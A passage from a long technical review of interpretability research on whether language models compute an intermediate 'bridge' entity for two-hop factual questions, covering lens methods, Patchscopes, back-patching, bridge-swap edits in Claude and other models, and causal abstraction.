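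Four of his questions form a series. The shortest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that takes more steps to resolve.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Hops to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
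| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

These questions allow shortcuts. Few international airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the inventor without working out the city. But if Astra had relied on this alone, the longer descriptions should not have lowered its score so much. Asking the question with the city left out, as Yang and colleagues would have done, would show how often a model can guess correctly. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps in some questions but thinks it unlikely for most. The estimate of four to five hops is rough because there were so few prompts.

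A wider set of tests also shows a jump from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the figure was about three minutes. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra between eight minutes and an hour. Astra also scored 100% on a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. If the prompt supplies the facts, chaining is much easier, so a lookup score like this is weak evidence about recall. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of the possible facts for each hop and repeated the problem, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly.

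Subramani suspects that Astra owes its improvement to looping. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B uses each of its 22 layers twice, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models. Looping could help when the bridge entity appears only after the layers that store the second fact, because the second pass takes it back through those layers.

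The news site The Information reported that Astra uses looping, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping but attributes most of its performance to better training methods and data. Looping alone is also not enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a looped transformer on invented facts, and it answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in a two-hop question during training.

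### What success on unlikely combinations shows

A high score on Greenblatt's questions is strong evidence against joint lookup. To answer the rubidium question from a joint table, a model would need an entry linking rubidium and the literature prize to Roger Martin du Gard, and it is hard to see what training text would contain that link. The same would be true of thousands of other pairs.

Correct answers to the number chains are also evidence against additive association, unlike correct answers to the country questions in SOCRATES. A model's associations with rubidium, such as alkali metals and atomic clocks, should not favour one novelist over another. Rubidium's atomic number, 37, does favour one, but only after the model has turned it into a year. To get such questions right regularly, a model has to derive a particular intermediate value and use it to select the next fact.

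There is some support for a shared second step. Training text lists prizewinners by year, which suggests that questions starting from elements and questions starting from members of Congress both use the same facts about who won in 1937. A model could in principle have a separate list of prizewinners for each kind of question, but that explanation is more complicated, and little in the training text would produce such lists. Comparing scores for the same prize years across different starting points would test this, since separate lists would probably have different gaps.

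All of this evidence comes from questions chosen because they are hard to answer without composing. The best-known edits use familiar questions, such as the one about the spider's legs, which a model may answer from memory even if it can compose. A high score on unlikely combinations therefore can't establish that an edit to a familiar question works through the mechanism that normally produces the answer.

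## Looking for the bridge entity in hidden states

Before researchers can edit a bridge entity, they have to find it. The usual tool is the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last. It takes W, the fixed matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores, and applies it early, to the vector at layer k:

readout at layer k = softmax(W × norm(h(k)))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Texas" ranks near the top at layer 15 during the Dallas question, the vector at that layer probably contains a representation of Texas.

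The method relies on all layers adding to the same vector. If a layer writes Texas in the direction that W translates as "Texas", the lens shows it immediately. But a model can also store Texas in another direction, and then the lens doesn't show it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example in which the logit lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, uses a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final output.

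The tuned lens is better at predicting the answer but worse at finding the bridge. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that it tends to skip to the final answer when a question has an unstated middle step. In their experiments on Claude, Gurnee and colleagues used another method, the Jacobian lens, which describes a state by its effect on the output.

A bridge entity may also be readable without contributing to the answer. Dallas and Texas are so closely associated that "Texas" may be readable at the word "Dallas" whatever the question asks. A model could then get Austin from a joint table without using the "Texas" information in the same vector. Barez and colleagues class the logit lens among methods that describe a state without intervening on it, so the logit lens alone can't show how the state affects the output.

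### Testing the two hops separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) combined the logit lens with a small edit. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds. These models are old and weak by current standards. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

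For the first hop, they applied the lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of "Stevie". Then they changed the song to "Thriller" and checked whether "Stevie" was more probable with the original song. In a second version, they kept the song but changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist". This test is stricter because both prompts contain the title "Superstition", which may bring up Stevie Wonder by association.

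For the second hop, they nudged the vector in the direction that raised the probability of "Stevie" fastest:

new vector = old vector + α × (direction of steepest increase for "Stevie")

They then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". In all three tests, a model that did nothing relevant would succeed about half the time. The table shows the success rate at each model's best layer.

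| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is fairly strong and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second is weaker and doesn't grow. This fits Press and colleagues' finding that the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger GPT-3 models.

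The 7B model's 71% is weaker evidence of a first hop than it looks, because it comes from the last layer, where the vector holds a prediction of the next word. "Stevie" may be likely there because writers often put a singer's name after such a description. There are also no later layers in which the model could use the name. The 63% for the stricter test comes from layer 20 of 32, so later layers could still perform the second hop.

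The 7B model passed both tests on at most 46% of prompts when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. If success on each hop were independent, we would expect about 0.71 × 0.64, or 45%. The peaks come from different layers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the model was more likely to use Stevie Wonder on prompts where it recalled him.

Results varied widely by type of question, which the averages don't show. When asked for the anthem of the country with a certain capital, the three models passed both tests on 68%, 82% and 66% of prompts. On many other types, their pass rates were near chance. As on SOCRATES, some of the best results came from a type of question whose bridge entity was a country.

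The second-hop test also counts only the direction of the change, so a tiny effect scores the same as a large one. Yang and colleagues looked for any sign of a two-step route and say that this route need not be the main one that determines the output. Their results therefore support the claim that such a route exists in some cases, but they don't establish the same-route premise.

### Where each hop happens

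In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated where in the model each hop takes place. They studied six Llama and Pythia models using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They first removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer".

The researchers read the hidden states with a method called Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a second prompt. This prompt lists names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends with a placeholder, which the vector replaces. The model then continues the list by naming and describing whatever the vector represents. Unlike the logit lens, this method can produce a full name. But the second run passes the vector through more layers, which might derive "John Lennon" from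 a vector that encoded only the song. The test was also generous, since the researchers tried every layer of the second run, generated three texts each time and counted a success if any of them named the bridge entity.

They found the bridge at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. When the model was right, they found the answer at the last word of the prompt in 71 to 86% of cases. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the averages were much closer, at layers 27 and 31.

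A simple account of these results is that the model retrieves John Lennon, attention passes that information to the last word, and the upper layers use it to produce Yoko Ono. Some sign of information passing to the last word appeared in 71 to 97% of cases. But in Llama 3 70B, the bridge became readable at the last word only at layer 35 on average, four layers after the answer did. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't refute this account, but they suggest it is incomplete.

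### Repairing failures by back-patching

If the bridge appears too late, the layers above it may not contain the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts. They used back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and lets the run continue. This adds no outside information but lets the model use its lower layers again, much as looping does in newer models.

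Back-patching repaired 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. A failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 40-layer model has 780 such pairs. The right answer may already have been the model's second or third choice, in which case almost any disturbance might sometimes have made it the first. Back-patching with a vector from an unrelated question would show how often that happens.

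Still, the pattern of successes supports the explanation. Back-patching at the end of the first phrase worked best with vectors from the lower layers, where the bridge forms, and never worked when vectors were copied into the highest layers. In four of the six models, the bridge also appeared later on average in questions that the model got wrong. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou instead find that failures often arise when the model extracts the attribute that the relation specifies.

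Longer questions fit the step-by-step account less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. On average, in Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-hop questions was readable at the last word by layer 4, but the first bridge entity did not appear at the head entity until between layers 5 and 6. They found no such reversal in two-hop questions.

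Liu and colleagues propose that early layers call up many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. An early answer could also be a guess. The researchers used questions for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each of its component facts, but they did not remove those it could have guessed. Disturbing the early states at the last few words harmed the performance of GPT-J, the weaker model, more than that of Llama 3 8B, as one would expect if weaker models rely more on guesses. A model that guesses early could still work through the steps later in the same run.

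### One model, two signatures

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to test whether a model handles all two-step tasks the same way. Their 18 tasks cover facts, translation, arithmetic, spelling and colours. Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new input. For example, given "Cape Fear", the model has to infer that it should give the birth year of the film's director. They left the relations out of the prompts to avoid pushing the model towards composition, whereas Biran and colleagues spelled them out.

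On four of the tasks, the compositionality gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model did just as well as the largest. Part of the gap came from having to infer the task. When the prompt also contained an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the 70-billion-parameter model's gap was much smaller. Written reasoning also helped, with OpenAI's o4-mini failing on 18% of such questions and GPT-4o on 49%.

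To see how the 3-billion-parameter model reached its correct answers, they scored the bridge by its reciprocal rank:

score = 1 ÷ (position of the bridge in the lens's ranking)

The score is 1 if the bridge ranks first and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. The result is the highest score across the layers and the words of the question.

The model's hidden states showed a different pattern in each task. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word such as "bogus", the opposite ("authentic") rose in the ranking and then gave way to the Spanish word ("auténtico"). When it had to go from a film to its director's year of birth, the year appeared but the director almost never did.

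Most questions (82%) scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. This split did not follow the logical form of the tasks. "Add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" produced different signatures, and scores on the second task varied widely from one number to the next.

Across tasks, the visibility of the bridge entity in the hidden states correlated only weakly with accuracy (r² = 0.22). On many tasks, the bridge was also visible when the model went on to give a wrong answer.

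The bridge entity's signature was more closely related to how the model arranges its inputs and answers. The better a single fixed shift mapped input vectors to answer vectors, the weaker the signature was (r² = 0.65 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.66 on average across five models). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training has made such tasks simple enough to do in one step. However, the 3-billion-parameter model's figure covers only the 12 tasks with enough correct answers. Three of those ask for a word's opposite in Spanish, German or French, so the figure rests on fewer than 12 independent cases.

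### Is the bridge absent or just unreadable?

The model might still compute the film's director but store the name in a form the logit lens can't read. Biran and colleagues provide some support for this. In early layers, Patchscopes often found a bridge entity that was not among the top tokens from translating the vector directly into vocabulary.

The problem is worse for names, because Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only for the first token of each bridge. For an opposite such as "authentic", that may be the whole word, but for Martin Scorsese it may be just "Martin", which does little to identify him. A hidden state could also identify Scorsese without making "Martin" likely as the next token.

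Khandelwal and Pavlick accept that their methods can decode only some of what a model represents. To address this, they first repeated the analysis with a different form of Patchscopes, copying each vector into a prompt of repeated random tokens and checking which token the model would repeat next. The two signatures remained broadly the same, but the link to the arrangement of inputs and answers fell to r² = 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better at reading these bridges. The second method also looks for single tokens, so both methods could miss the directors for the same reason.

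Their second and more persuasive reply is an interchange intervention. They copied a state with a readable bridge into runs on another task with the same first step, for example from a question about a company's chief executive to one about its headquarters. Some of the receiving runs already had a readable bridge (a score of at least 0.5), and others did not (0.2 or less). If every run used the bridge and the lens merely failed to detect it in some, the copied state should affect both groups about equally.

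The effects differed clearly between the groups, and in the two tasks about companies they were larger in runs with a readable bridge. This suggests that the lens detects a real difference in how the model processes the questions. It also modestly supports the same-route premise for the first group, because the edit worked better where the model already had a bridge.

The researchers copied entire states, which can contain more than the bridge entity. When they copied states between the two arithmetic tasks, the edit mainly carried over the finished answer from the other run. The effects were also smaller in the company tasks than in the translation tasks, so the comparison can't establish how the model answers the questions about films.

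### Sorting questions by the route they take

In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the SOCRATES team, sorted questions by the model's behaviour before examining its internals. A question went into the shortcut set if, for example, the model could still answer it with part of the wording hidden. It went into the latent-reasoning set if the model showed no such shortcut, knew both facts and named the right bridge when it wrote out its steps. For Llama 2 7B, this gave 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 latent-reasoning questions.

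The researchers then applied the logit lens at the head entity, such as Machu Picchu, and took the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. They counted how many of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about Peru, instead of looking only for "Peru". This makes the measure less dependent on the first token of a name. They did the same for the answer, Spanish. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

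| Set of questions | Tokens related to the bridge | Tokens related to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | 58% | 38% |
| Shortcut | 5% | 35% |

The answer left a similar trace in both sets, but the bridge was prominent in only one. The researchers turned this difference into a test, the Attribute Rate Ratio:

ARR = log(share related to the bridge ÷ share related to the answer)

A positive value indicates latent reasoning, while zero or a negative value indicates a shortcut. The test agreed with the original sorting about 90% of the time in eight models. This agreement rate does not measure how accurately the test identifies what the models do, because the sorting itself has errors. For example, a model that can answer a shortened question may still compose when it sees the full one.

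To test whether the models used the bridge, Yang, Sun and colleagues lowered the scores of words related to it and converted the altered scores back into a hidden state. The answer became less likely. But some of those words were also related to the answer, so the edit may have weakened the answer directly. They also report this test only for the latent-reasoning questions. If the same edit had little effect on shortcut questions, the evidence that it removed a step the model relies on would be much stronger.

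Training can also change how strongly the bridge entity appears in a model's hidden states, even when the questions stay the same. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on text where head entities and answers appeared together, the share of bridge-related tokens on the latent-reasoning questions fell from 58% to 27%.

An edit result therefore holds for the model and the questions tested. If swapping "authentic" for another word changes the Spanish answer as expected, that is some evidence about how the model translates opposites, but little about how it answers questions about film directors' dates. Even a result for one sum may not hold for the next, because the signatures varied so much within a single arithmetic task.

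Researchers need to read the bridge entity from the hidden states to know where to edit, so they tend to test the questions on which the model is most likely to compose. Suppose they find a bridge in 40 of 100 correctly answered questions and the edit works in 36. The edit's success rate is 90%, but they have evidence of a usable bridge in only 36% of the questions. Researchers could make such results easier to interpret by starting from every question the model answers correctly and reporting how many had no bridge they could find.

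## Swapping the middle step inside Claude models

The strongest evidence that a language model computes a middle step and then uses it comes from two studies in which Anthropic's researchers replaced the bridge entity inside Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed Texas to California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. The 2026 study with the spider example used a simpler edit and tested newer models on many more questions.

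### The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with 30 million units called features. Only a small share of the features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers label a feature after reading passages that activate it.

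They then build a replacement model for each prompt by replacing the MLPs with the features. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms for whatever the features don't reproduce. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. This gives an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows are these effects. Finally, they remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little and manually group features with related meanings.

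Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the features for "capital" activate a group that promotes capital cities in general. That group and the Texas features then activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, but that this reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut. The last step could also be additive association, since it combines Texas with capitals in general.

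The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but hardly affected the general capitals group, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the general capitals group but left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the general capitals group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

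These tests are good evidence for the first hop, because the Texas features depend on Dallas and not on the word "capital". They don't measure well how much the normal answer depends on Texas, because the researchers set each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual value. For example, if a group normally adds 1 of the 5 points in Austin's score, deleting it leaves 4 points, but setting it to minus four times its usual value leaves none.

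### California in place of Texas

To find features for another state, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento".

Replacements other than U.S. states could also change the answer, but some worked only when the researchers injected them more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism the original prompt activates. Any shortcut from Dallas to Austin would compete equally with every replacement, so it can't explain the difference. More likely, the second step responds best to U.S. states. If so, that step is less general than a "capital of" step that works on any bridge entity.

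The swap may also not be fully selective. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, and the state's government is in Austin. This feature may therefore be more closely tied to Austin than a pure representation of the state would be, and exchanging it for a Californian counterpart could insert part of the answer along with the state. Lindsey and colleagues don't consider the feature's connection to law and government especially relevant to the Dallas prompt.

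The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. Even these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers also found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they studied. For example, when Claude names Michael Jordan's sport, one path to "basketball" starts from Jordan and another from the word "sport". The Dallas study shows that a bridge swap can work in one model on a familiar question, but not how often such swaps work.

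### The Jacobian lens

The later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require a replacement model. The lens describes a state by the words that the state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final vector changes when one nudges each number in a middle-layer vector. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for a thousand prompts and averaged them:

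J(k) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t)

In this formula, k is the layer, t is the position of the nudge and t′ is the same position or any later one. The readout then works like the logit lens, with J(k) standing in for all the layers that remain:

readout at layer k = softmax(W × norm(J(k) × h(k)))

If J(k) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Each row of W × J(k) is a direction that corresponds to one token, such as "spider", and the researchers call it that token's lens vector. A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general readiness to output "spider" and how it uses the concept of spiders in that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general readiness.

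In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful readouts between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Before that the readouts are mostly noise, and after that they show the next word.

Theorists disagree about what the average captures. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat it as the best linear approximation of the remaining layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that this argument assumes normally distributed states, which transformers don't have, and that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any single one. By their analysis, the lens amplifies a direction according to a product:

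gain = size of its effect × consistency across later positions × consistency across contexts

The size of the effect is the average change in the final state when one nudges the model along that direction. The lens therefore favours directions that are effective at changing the output. This makes it useful for editing, but edits succeed partly because the method selects for such directions, so the same-route premise needs separate evidence.

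### How often the swap works

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each lens vector the state contains and exchange the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

new h = h + V × (c with its two entries exchanged − c)

V holds the two lens vectors, and its pseudoinverse, V⁺, gives the amount of each in the state. If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" before the swap, it contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" afterwards. The researchers make this swap at every token position.

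The test used 50 two-hop prompts, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category as the true bridge. A trial succeeded only if the answer that matched the replacement became the model's first choice. The success rate was 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the swap did not insert the answer itself, the successes rule out pure joint lookup on the questions where it worked.

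A second experiment tested whether the lens directions are the part of the bridge's representation that matters. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a probe, a vector for the bridge derived without the lens. They averaged the model's states over prompts that implied the same bridge through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all bridges. They split each probe into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for only 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

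| Part of the bridge that the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two names | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the bridge's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder makes up much the larger part of the probe, but swapping it changed fewer than half as many answers. Most of those changes disappeared when the researchers stopped the new bridge from re-entering the lens directions. In this experiment, the edited bridge therefore affected the answer almost entirely through a narrow set of directions. This supports the case for selectivity, because the edit can work without changing most of the state.

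The researchers also tested whether the same swap would work for many questions, as it did when they exchanged France for China. They used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve pairs of concepts per question, for a total of 192 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled its strength.

These trials support only part of the third premise, because the prompts name the country, so the model has no first hop to perform. The model could still use a separate set of capitals for questions that only describe the country. Making the same swap in "the capital of France is" and "the capital of the country that makes champagne is" would test this more directly.

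### Did the swap insert the answer?

The selectivity premise fails if the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" partly encode the answers 8 and 6. Suppose a tenth of each animal's vector points towards its number of legs. A state with 10 units of "spider" then contains 1 unit of 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" replaces that unit with 1 unit of 6, as does swapping 8 for 6 directly. If this replacement were what made the animal swap change the model's answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

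Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap at different layers, using the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5. At the median, the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth than the answer swap. This is strong evidence against a hidden answer as the general explanation, although both swaps could still take effect at the same depth on some questions.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raised a related objection in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Anthropic had invited him to comment on the study, along with Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. His example is the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities, or both might contain a general "Frenchness". The model could then work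 out in parallel that it needs a capital and that champagne is French, and add the two together. This is additive association plus the claim that the bridge ("France") and the answer ("Paris") share a direction.

Nanda thinks the timing test makes it unlikely that "France" and "Paris" both work by carrying Frenchness. If they did, swapping either should be about equally effective in the middle layers, but swapping the bridge was much more effective there. The same result counts against the simpler idea that the two vectors merely resemble each other.

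The test doesn't rule out every form of additive association. A model could form a state for French things in its early layers and add it to "capital cities" in later ones, without storing Paris until the sum was complete. Swapping the early state would then also take effect in earlier layers than swapping Paris. To exclude this, researchers would have to make swaps in questions where the order of the steps matters, such as those about a father's mother and a mother's father.

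Arithmetic gives some evidence of ordered steps. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only near the end. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the answer. Loose associations with 4, 17, 2 and 7 would not produce these values in this order. This establishes that Claude can chain steps within one forward pass, but not that it does so when asked about a familiar capital.

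### Results in other models

Nanda repeated several of the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. On two-hop facts, swapping the bridge had a weak effect and they found swapping the answer to "strictly dominate", whereas in Claude the comparison favoured the bridge. On some prompts, the two swaps were about equally effective. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are linearly related. If he is right, Frenchness may explain Qwen's results well but Claude's poorly.

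The arithmetic and poetry experiments did not replicate at all. Nanda says experimenter error or a weaker model could explain this. A test with questions in several languages did replicate, and he accepts the study's central claim that models store intermediate results in a common internal space.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports success rates closer to Anthropic's. On a Qwen model, the two-hop swap worked in 52% of trials, and applying the same swap to many questions worked in 42% of 192 trials. Two other models did worse, with 29% and 6% on the two-hop swap and 38% and 13% when one swap was applied to many questions. The study also found that in models that loop, researchers must repeat the edit on every remaining pass through the layers.

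Nanda's experiment is a reason not to compare models by these success rates alone. A model could reach 52% because it uses the bridge, as Claude seems to, or because its vectors for countries and capitals overlap. Only a comparison with answer swaps can distinguish these explanations.

### What the failed swaps could mean

The swap failed in 46% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 30% on the two larger models. Some of these failures probably come from the lens, which has one vector per token and can therefore miss a bridge whose name takes several tokens. A single token can also be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which might stand for photoperiodism. If a lens vector captures only part of the bridge, the swap leaves the rest in place.

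The 192 trials fit this explanation, since swaps failed mostly where the original concept was weakly present in the lens before the edit. Countries were the most strongly present and the easiest to swap, while number words were weakly present and swapped poorly. The extra successes at double strength also make sense if an ordinary swap moves too little of the concept.

But a shortcut would produce much the same pattern. If a model gets "Austin" mainly from "Dallas", "Texas" may be weak in the lens because the model hardly uses it, and only a stronger swap will outweigh the shortcut. The researchers face this ambiguity with number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the lens directions, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

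Some failures may have nothing to do with either. When replacements are chosen at random, the model may not have learned the fact that the new bridge requires. Researchers could identify these cases by asking the model the second question directly about each replacement. The score also depends only on the model's first choice, so a swap that raises the new answer from fiftieth place to second counts as a failure.

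Deleting concepts better shows what the unedited answer depends on, because it inserts nothing that could activate an unused path. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words among the model's ten most likely outputs. When they did this across the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while ordinary text prediction suffered much less. This is better evidence for the same-route premise than any of the swaps, but the deleted directions could include those for the relation and the topic as well as the bridge. Deleting only the bridge's direction for each question would show how much of the lost accuracy it accounts for.

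Other results from the same study suggest that a model doesn't always use a concept that is readable in the lens. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was about as readable in the lens for both tasks, so the model must also have represented the language in some other way, which it used for writing. If it can similarly answer familiar two-hop questions without using the readable bridge concept, swapping that concept could fail to change the answer.

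### Wider edits and a wrong airport

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tested whether swapping a single token is too narrow an edit. They studied models that take images as well as text, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B, and used national flags in place of verbal clues. When they showed the model a Canadian flag and swapped "Canada" for "Australia", it named the country as Australia. But when they asked for the capital, the model still answered "Ottawa" after the same swap.

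Huang and Wang then edited the model's state along 25 directions for each country. An algorithm chose the directions that best reconstructed what was distinctive about the state for that country's flag, and they excluded the names of the capitals. When they replaced the part of the state along these directions with the corresponding part from a run on an Australian flag, the answer changed to "Canberra". Across many pairs of flags, editing even five directions per country changed the capital the model named for nearly every pair.

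This makes it more plausible that some of Claude's failures come from edits that control the middle step too weakly. But the wider edit is less selective. The directions for Canada include one for "maple", so the edit transfers associations along with the country. Even with the word "Canberra" excluded, other directions may still point partly towards it. The wider the edit, the more it resembles copying the entire state, which produced the new answer every time in these experiments.

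The wider edit also failed on some questions. When Huang and Wang changed Ireland to Tunisia, the model's answer for the capital changed from Dublin to Tunis and its answer for the currency code from EUR to TND, but its answers for the internet domain and calling code did not change to Tunisia's. In another test, they showed the model a country's flag and asked for the code of an international airport serving that country's capital. For Denmark, the model answered "CPH", for Copenhagen. After they changed Denmark to Jamaica, it answered "SIN", for Singapore, instead of "KIN", for Kingston. The edit removed the old answer without producing the correct one, so it was not clean.

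On such longer questions, editing both the capital and the country worked better than editing the country alone. If the model always derived the capital from the country after the edit, also editing the capital should have made little difference. One explanation is that the original capital was already in the model's internal state, as it would be if representing a country also represented its attributes. Another is that the model could derive the capital from the flag without using the edited directions.

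Huang and Wang also tested more directly whether the model needs the country to name its capital. They first showed the model a plain grey image and inserted the part of the state that stood for the country. With 35 directions, this restored the correct capital about 85% of the time. They then showed the flag and replaced the same part of the state with its counterpart from the grey image. In only 15% of cases, the part was both enough to restore the answer and necessary for the original answer.

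For most of these questions, the edited directions could produce the answer, but the model could also answer without them. This doesn't prove that it used a shortcut, because other parts of the state may hold a second copy of the country. Still, a successful swap gives the least information about the model's normal route in cases like this. Huang and Wang repeated the test with 25 directions on nine models from three families. In each family, larger models needed the country directions less often to name the capital.

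## Causal abstraction: what a successful edit establishes

The swaps inside Claude produced success rates. To turn a success rate into a claim about the model's method, a researcher has to propose an algorithm, say where in the network each step happens, and work out which results would count against it. The theory of causal abstraction gives a way to do this, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets it out for neural networks.

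### Two models and a map between them

A causal model is a pair (Σ, F), where Σ lists the variables and the values each one can take, and F contains a rule for each variable that gives its value from the others. The simple model for two-hop questions, H, composes two rules, first bridge = f(city) and then answer = g(bridge, relation).

An intervention replaces a rule with a constant. For example, it sets the bridge to Florida whatever the city is.

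A neural network, L, is also a causal model. Its variables are the numbers in its vectors, and its weights fix the rules. None of these numbers is labelled "Texas", so the researcher must propose an alignment map. The map assigns a set of the network's numbers to each variable of the simple model, such as Π(bridge) to the bridge, and leaves the rest unassigned. It also includes a function, τ, that translates the network's states into values of the simple model.

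Translating inputs and outputs is easy, because the word "Austin" stands for Austin. For the bridge, Geiger and colleagues stipulate that whatever state the network has at the chosen place during the Dallas question counts as "Texas", because the simple model gives the bridge that value on the same question. This is a proposal, which the edits then test.

The test is an interchange intervention, which copies the state at the chosen place from a run on a source question into a run on a base question. In the simple model, she makes the matching change by giving the bridge the value it has on the source question. The simple model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the two always agree:

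τ(L with edit i, run on x) = H with the matching edit ω(i), run on τ(x)

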